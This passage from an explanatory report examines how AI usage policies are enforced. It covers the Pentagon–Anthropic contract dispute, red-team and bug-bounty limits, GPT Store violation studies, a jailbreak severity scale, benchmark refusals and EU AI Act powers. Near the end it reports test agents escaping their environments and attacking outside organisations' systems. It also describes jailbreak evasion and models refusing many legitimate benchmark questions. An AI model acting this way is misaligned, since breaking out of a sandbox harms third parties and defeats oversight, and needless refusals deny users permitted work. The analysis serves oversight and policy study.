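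Civilian agencies came close to adopting a similar rule. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which arranges purchasing for much of the federal government, drafted a contract clause for AI systems that included an "any lawful" licence and a bar on refusals. The June 2026 version dropped both.

The bar on refusals would have gone further than the licence, which alone would still have let the provider's safeguards block a request. Under the bar, each wrongful refusal could have put the provider in breach of contract. Claude's refusals at the public health agency would have been contract violations instead of a technical problem to fix. Providers can't promise that a model will never wrongly refuse, so a strict bar would have pushed them to remove safeguards from government versions altogether.

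### Who should decide

The Pentagon's case begins with democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off a programme's funding, but the public has no vote on Anthropic's board. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. It argues that decisions about war must remain with officials who answer to the president and the people. It adds that a supplier's power to withhold or alter important technology is an operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage.

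This is a good argument against letting a supplier approve individual operations. A commander can't wait for a company's approval, and its executives won't have the information needed to judge the mission. The argument is weaker against restrictions that both sides accepted before the work began. The Pentagon signed a contract containing Anthropic's two restrictions in 2025 and could have left the contract when it no longer wanted them.

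Whether a refusal amounts to a "veto", as Hegseth called it, depends on the alternatives. A supplier that declines a use stops only its own participation if other companies offer comparable models. Its refusal can constrain the military in practice if it has a unique capability or if removing its model would take months. Hegseth's remark about the many other vendors suggests that the Pentagon had comparable alternatives, although the long phase-out shows that switching was difficult.

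A supplier has the strongest case for limits where it knows more than the customer. Anthropic trains Claude and has seen how it fails, so its opinion that the model shouldn't choose whom to kill deserves the same attention as an engine maker's warning about maximum speed. The Pentagon can test a model itself, but rare failures are hard to find and a single one could be lethal. This argument would no longer apply if the technology became reliable enough.

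Anthropic objects to mass surveillance partly over reliability and partly over values. The company has no special expertise in how much surveillance a democracy should tolerate, but it may still decline to take part, as a printing company may turn down work it finds objectionable. Anyone can decline on these grounds, so the objection doesn't give Anthropic any authority over what the government does with other companies' tools.

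Amodei's point about the law is harder for the government to answer. Many limits on surveillance have depended on the labor it takes as well as on law. If an analyst needs a day to piece together one person's movements from purchased data, an agency will do it for a few hundred suspects. If a model can do it in a minute, the agency could do it for a whole city without any change in the law, and "all lawful purposes" would cover it as long as the law allows such purchases. OpenAI's March addition is a partial concession of this point, since a ban on surveillance with bought data would be unnecessary if the law already prevented it.

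Congress is the right body to close that gap. A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used, while a contract term covers only one supplier's model and can be renegotiated. But Congress may take years to act, and a supplier's refusal can prevent some harm in the meantime and bring the gap to public attention.

The most defensible arrangement is for the government to decide which lawful uses it wants, for each supplier to decide which it will support, and for either to refuse or end a contract if they disagree. Under this arrangement, the Pentagon could have ended the July 2025 contract at once. It could also have kept Claude out of contractors' military systems, since otherwise a subcontractor could have brought the model back in. Ordinary procurement rules may have been enough for that, as Lin suggested, without declaring an American company a threat to national security.

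## Testing whether a policy is enforced

Anthropic had no way to check whether the Pentagon was following the company's two restrictions on Claude Gov. Regulators, journalists and business customers face a similar problem with most usage policies, because they can read the rules but can't see how the model is being used. They can still learn a good deal by examining one rule at a time. A verdict on the policy as a whole means little, because a provider may enforce its ban on malware well and barely enforce its ban on cheating at school.

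### A procedure for an outside judge

1. Copy the exact wording of the rule and its date, and choose one route to the model, such as the provider's own app. A verdict about the app doesn't carry over to a cloud reseller.
2. Describe a breach concretely enough that two people would agree on whether it had happened. If they can't agree, the provider's reviewers probably can't either.
3. Find out who can see a breach. Contracts, storage settings and technical documentation show who holds the prompts and outputs, but the decisive fact may be somewhere else, such as in a recruiter's calendar.
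4. Find out who can stop a breach. The best evidence comes from trying, with the provider's permission, since someone who asks for ransomware as a test may lose their account.
5. Find out what follows a breach. Ask how many sanctions the provider has imposed under this particular rule and how long it took. An outsider can also report real violations and time the response.
6. Find out who can change or waive the rule. Compare dated versions of the policy and look for clauses that allow exceptions.
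7. Call the rule an operational limit only if there is evidence that somebody prevents breaches, or detects and punishes them. Where evidence is missing, record the answer as unknown.

These are the results for three of Anthropic's rules:

| | Ban on malware, on Anthropic's own app | Duty of human review, when a firm ranks job applicants with Claude | Ban on mass surveillance of Americans, on Claude Gov in early 2026 |
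|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see a breach? | Anthropic, in the conversation | The firm; Anthropic can see only the ranking | The Pentagon |
| Who can stop it? | Anthropic | The firm | The Pentagon, unless the model refuses |
| What follows a breach? | A block, a warning or a ban | Usually nothing, unless someone complains; Anthropic could then suspend the firm | Nothing, unless Anthropic learns of it; it could then try to end the contract |
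| Who can change or waive the rule? | Anthropic, which relaxes some safeguards for verified security professionals | Anthropic | Anthropic, under heavy pressure from the customer |
| What evidence would settle it? | Block rates on new harmful and harmless requests; sanctions for malware | Time spent per applicant; rankings that reviewers changed; planted errors that they caught | Prompt logs and the legal basis for each search, examined by an inspector with a security clearance |
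| Verdict | Operational limit, though some jailbreaks will succeed | Stated rule, until the firm produces the evidence | Stated rule, as far as Anthropic is concerned |

Anthropic depends on the customer in both the hiring and surveillance cases, but an outsider has a better chance of learning the truth about hiring. A rejected applicant knows about the rejection and can complain to a regulator or sue, which may force the firm to produce its records. People under secret surveillance don't know they have anything to complain about.

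### What each kind of evidence can miss

Companies' enforcement counts, such as Anthropic's totals of banned accounts, show that a provider acts against some users, but they don't measure how many violations it misses or how well it enforces any particular rule.

Red-team tests measure the safeguards directly, but only against the attacks that the testers thought of. Even a perfect result leaves some doubt. If n independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate p that fits the result with 95% confidence is given by

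(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly p = 3/n

After 300 failures, the true success rate could therefore still be 1%. At that rate, an attacker who automates 1,000 attempts would almost certainly get through. Real attackers also learn from their failures, which the formula doesn't account for. Anyone judging a test should also check which safeguards were running. OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran without the production classifiers, so it probably understates how well the finished product resists attack.

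A bug bounty attracts more people for longer, but they look for what the company pays for. Anthropic's 2025 bounty rewarded answers to questions about weapons, so it might not have revealed anything about fraud however long it ran. Someone who finds a working jailbreak may also prefer to use it or sell it. If a bounty produces no reports, the safeguards may be strong or the reward may be too small.

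Government testers can bring knowledge of weapons that few companies have. But a security agency has little reason to test the rules on hiring or spam, and it may keep its results secret. Governments also buy these models, and the Pentagon would be a poor judge of whether a supplier enforces limits on its own use of a model.

Researchers can measure enforcement on a live service without the provider's help. The violations they find have got past every safeguard, but researchers can look only where the service is open to the public.

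### Counting rule-breakers in the GPT Store

The largest measurement of this kind covered custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions, files and tools. Anyone can publish one in OpenAI's GPT Store. OpenAI uses automated systems, human reviewers and user reports to look for GPTs that break its rules.

*GPTRACKER* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this worked in 2024. Every two weeks between 26 March and 23 October, a program searched the store for each of 10,000 common English words, collecting 755,297 custom GPTs in total. A small OpenAI model read each one's name, description and suggested opening questions, and scored it for 11 kinds of prohibited use. Two researchers checked the 3,166 GPTs that scored above a threshold. Both considered 2,051 of them violations, or about 0.27% of the collection.

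The most common categories were illegal activity, with 710 GPTs, and fraud, with 544. One builder published 97 GPTs in four hours, all meant to get AI-written text past detection software. Another tool for the same purpose had 300,000 recorded interactions.

The figure of 2,051 is a minimum, because the researchers searched only in English and could recognise only GPTs that advertised their purpose. They also scanned the web addresses that builders had linked to and found that 446 GPTs led to 50 sites that security companies had labelled as phishing, malware or spam. Most of these GPTs posed as legitimate services, such as trading platforms.

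A GPT that breaks the store's rules may not do what it advertises, because the underlying model can still refuse. Shen and colleagues asked 1,314 of these GPTs the opening questions their builders had written. In conversations that used no extra tools, the GPTs answered 84% of the questions in the malware category but 46% of those in the hate speech category. The store's review had let through GPTs in both categories, but the model's training still blocked much of the hate speech.

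On 11 September 2024, the researchers reported 1,804 GPTs to OpenAI. Two weeks later, 1,316 of them (73%) were gone, and OpenAI gradually removed more. Many had been in the store for months. OpenAI could evidently enforce its rules once it was given a list of GPTs to check, so its main weakness was detection. Removals didn't always last, either. Five builders published replacements, and one of them just deleted the word "JAILBROKEN" from the name.

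A newer study found a far higher rate of violations among medical GPTs. In *Do No Harm?*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026) examined 1,500 of the 6,233 medical GPTs they found in the store in January 2026. They classified 49.8% as breaking OpenAI's policies, including 54.3% of the 1,000 most popular.

This doesn't mean that enforcement had collapsed since 2024. Shen and colleagues had left out health advice because OpenAI's rules on it were becoming unclear. Ogundoyin and colleagues had to turn the same vague rules into their own criteria, which Gemini 3.1 Pro applied. They then set the threshold for a violation with a clustering method that divides scores into two groups, so it would label some GPTs "non-compliant" even if all of them followed the rules. Human reviewers agreed with about 90% of the classifications, but they were applying the researchers' reading of the policy. The study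 is better evidence that the rule is vague than that half of all medical GPTs break it.

OpenAI requires custom GPTs that connect to outside services to link to a privacy policy, but it doesn't review what the policy contains, according to *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025). The policy links worked for 92 of the 109 outside domains in that study, and one of the broken links was a placeholder address that the builder had never replaced. In 2026, Ogundoyin and colleagues could open the policies of only 73 of the 170 medical GPTs with such connections. A working link doesn't guarantee clear disclosure. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystem* (2025) found that only 5.8% of these connections clearly disclosed what data they collected. A program could find every dead link in the store in a few hours, so the difficulty of detection doesn't explain why OpenAI leaves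 them there.

### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

A count of successful jailbreaks gives the same weight to one that produces a rude poem and one that produces working malware. After Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit suspected jailbreaks of Fable 5.

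An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 requires output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up an expert's work, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
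- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher is keeping secret, can score 0.

The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. If capability gain is 0, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or well known it is. Otherwise, Anthropic can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. It might raise the level if no fix will be available soon, for example, or if the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software. This discretion matters because adding the scores can underrate a narrow, obscure technique that gives experts a very dangerous ability.

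Capability gain depends on what else is available, so the same output can rate as severe one year and trivial later. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that could find it then, when no other tool could, would have given attackers a great advantage. Every scanner now detects it, so a jailbreak that led a model to find it would be CJS-0.

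If other models could write the same exploit, as Anthropic reported, the Amazon researchers' bypass of Fable 5 gave attackers almost no new capability and probably belonged at or near the bottom of the scale. A shared scale might have helped Anthropic and the government discuss how serious the bypass was. But the score depends on which tools the assessor counts as available to attackers, and Anthropic, which had the most to lose from a high score, made the comparison itself.

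The draft covers only cybersecurity, so a jailbreak that helps someone grow a pathogen has no rating. It also excludes fraud that involves no malware or hacking, and it doesn't cover breaches that need no jailbreak, such as those by an approved user who attacks a system without permission. Because it rates one technique at a time, it can't be used to estimate how many other jailbreaks exist, how many people have used the one being rated, or what harm they did.

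### Why outsiders couldn't fully test Fable 5

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in the newsletter The Batch, reports that organisations that compare AI models ran into Anthropic's safeguards as soon as Fable 5 came out. Testers who used the API got refusals unless they had turned on the fallback to Opus 4.8. Claude Code switched to Opus automatically but recorded the switch in a separate log entry instead of in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested.

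Vals AI, which tests models on professional tasks, scored Fable 5 in two ways. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus answered the flagged questions. When Vals counted each refusal as a failure, the score fell to 55.56% and the model ranked 94th. Neither score measures Fable 5's knowledge of science. On Vals' overall index, the two methods gave almost the same result, 75.14% and 74.92%, so a reader who saw only the index would hardly have noticed the effect of the refusals.

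Results on long tasks were harder to attribute to one model. In Agents' Last Exam, a test of extended work by agents, the safeguards affected about 35% of tasks, and Opus sometimes took over partway through.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic's 30-day storage rule would have required it to hand over its private questions. The tests lose their value if a developer can train a model on those questions.

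These organisations were trying to measure ability, but their difficulties matter just as much for judging enforcement. Vals reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. This is good evidence that the classifiers were running, but weak evidence that they would stop a criminal, because exam questions don't hide their subject. To measure how much danger the classifiers remove, a tester would have to ask the model the same questions with the classifiers off. Only the few organisations with access to Mythos 5 could come close to doing that. Any result also needs a date, because Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time, as it did for biology in August.

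### What EU law requires

A regulator can demand access that private testers must request. The EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models, but it mentions usage policies mainly as something to document. Under *Annex XII*, a provider must tell companies that build on its model which acceptable use policies apply. Annex XI requires the same information in the technical documentation, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* says providers must give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, on request. A company could meet both requirements without enforcing its policy.

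Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, which are the most capable models, whose failures or misuse could cause large-scale harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that companies signing the EU's code must identify such risks, reduce them and keep monitoring them after release. A provider that stopped enforcing its ban on malware could therefore face consequences under these rules if its model could support major cyberattacks, but one that stopped enforcing its ban on academic cheating probably would not.

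The Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these providers since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it request documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself if these aren't enough to judge compliance or if it suspects a systemic risk. Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to comply with the rules, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

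*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission can evaluate a model, and it could remove most of the obstacles that Fable 5's testers met. The Commission can ask for access to the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model. It can request every level of access that the provider's employees have, and more if the evaluation requires it. The provider must make sure that no technical or other constraint seriously impedes the evaluation. The Commission could presumably use these powers to test a model with its classifiers on and then off. It can also make the provider stop logging the tests where confidentiality requires it, which would protect secret test questions.

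The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work, after considering their business ties with providers over at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the law. A provider facing a fine gets at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings.

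### How the Commission has used its powers

So far, the Commission has mostly asked companies for information. In August it sent requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* adds that the questions covered how companies monitor the use of their models after release, what access they give outside evaluators and whether they act on the evaluators' advice. The answers could be useful evidence about usage policies, but the Commission hasn't published them.

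In October attention turned to OpenAI and Anthropic. Over the summer, AI agents they were testing had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face, and Claude had attacked three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests addressed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

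By 6 December, the Commission was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open that month or in January. Legal experts doubt that the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. According to the report, the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk.

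Even a successful case might reveal little about usage policies, because no customer broke a rule in either incident. It would mainly establish how far the Act applies inside a company's own laboratory. The Commission has not yet brought a case about misuse, which would have to address whether a provider did enough to stop its users.

The Commission may also lack the staff to use its strongest powers often. Before those powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In July, Virkkunen announced plans to expand the EU's capacity to evaluate models and have it operating by 2027, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen*. Until then, the Commission will probably have to rely largely on documents that the providers write themselves.
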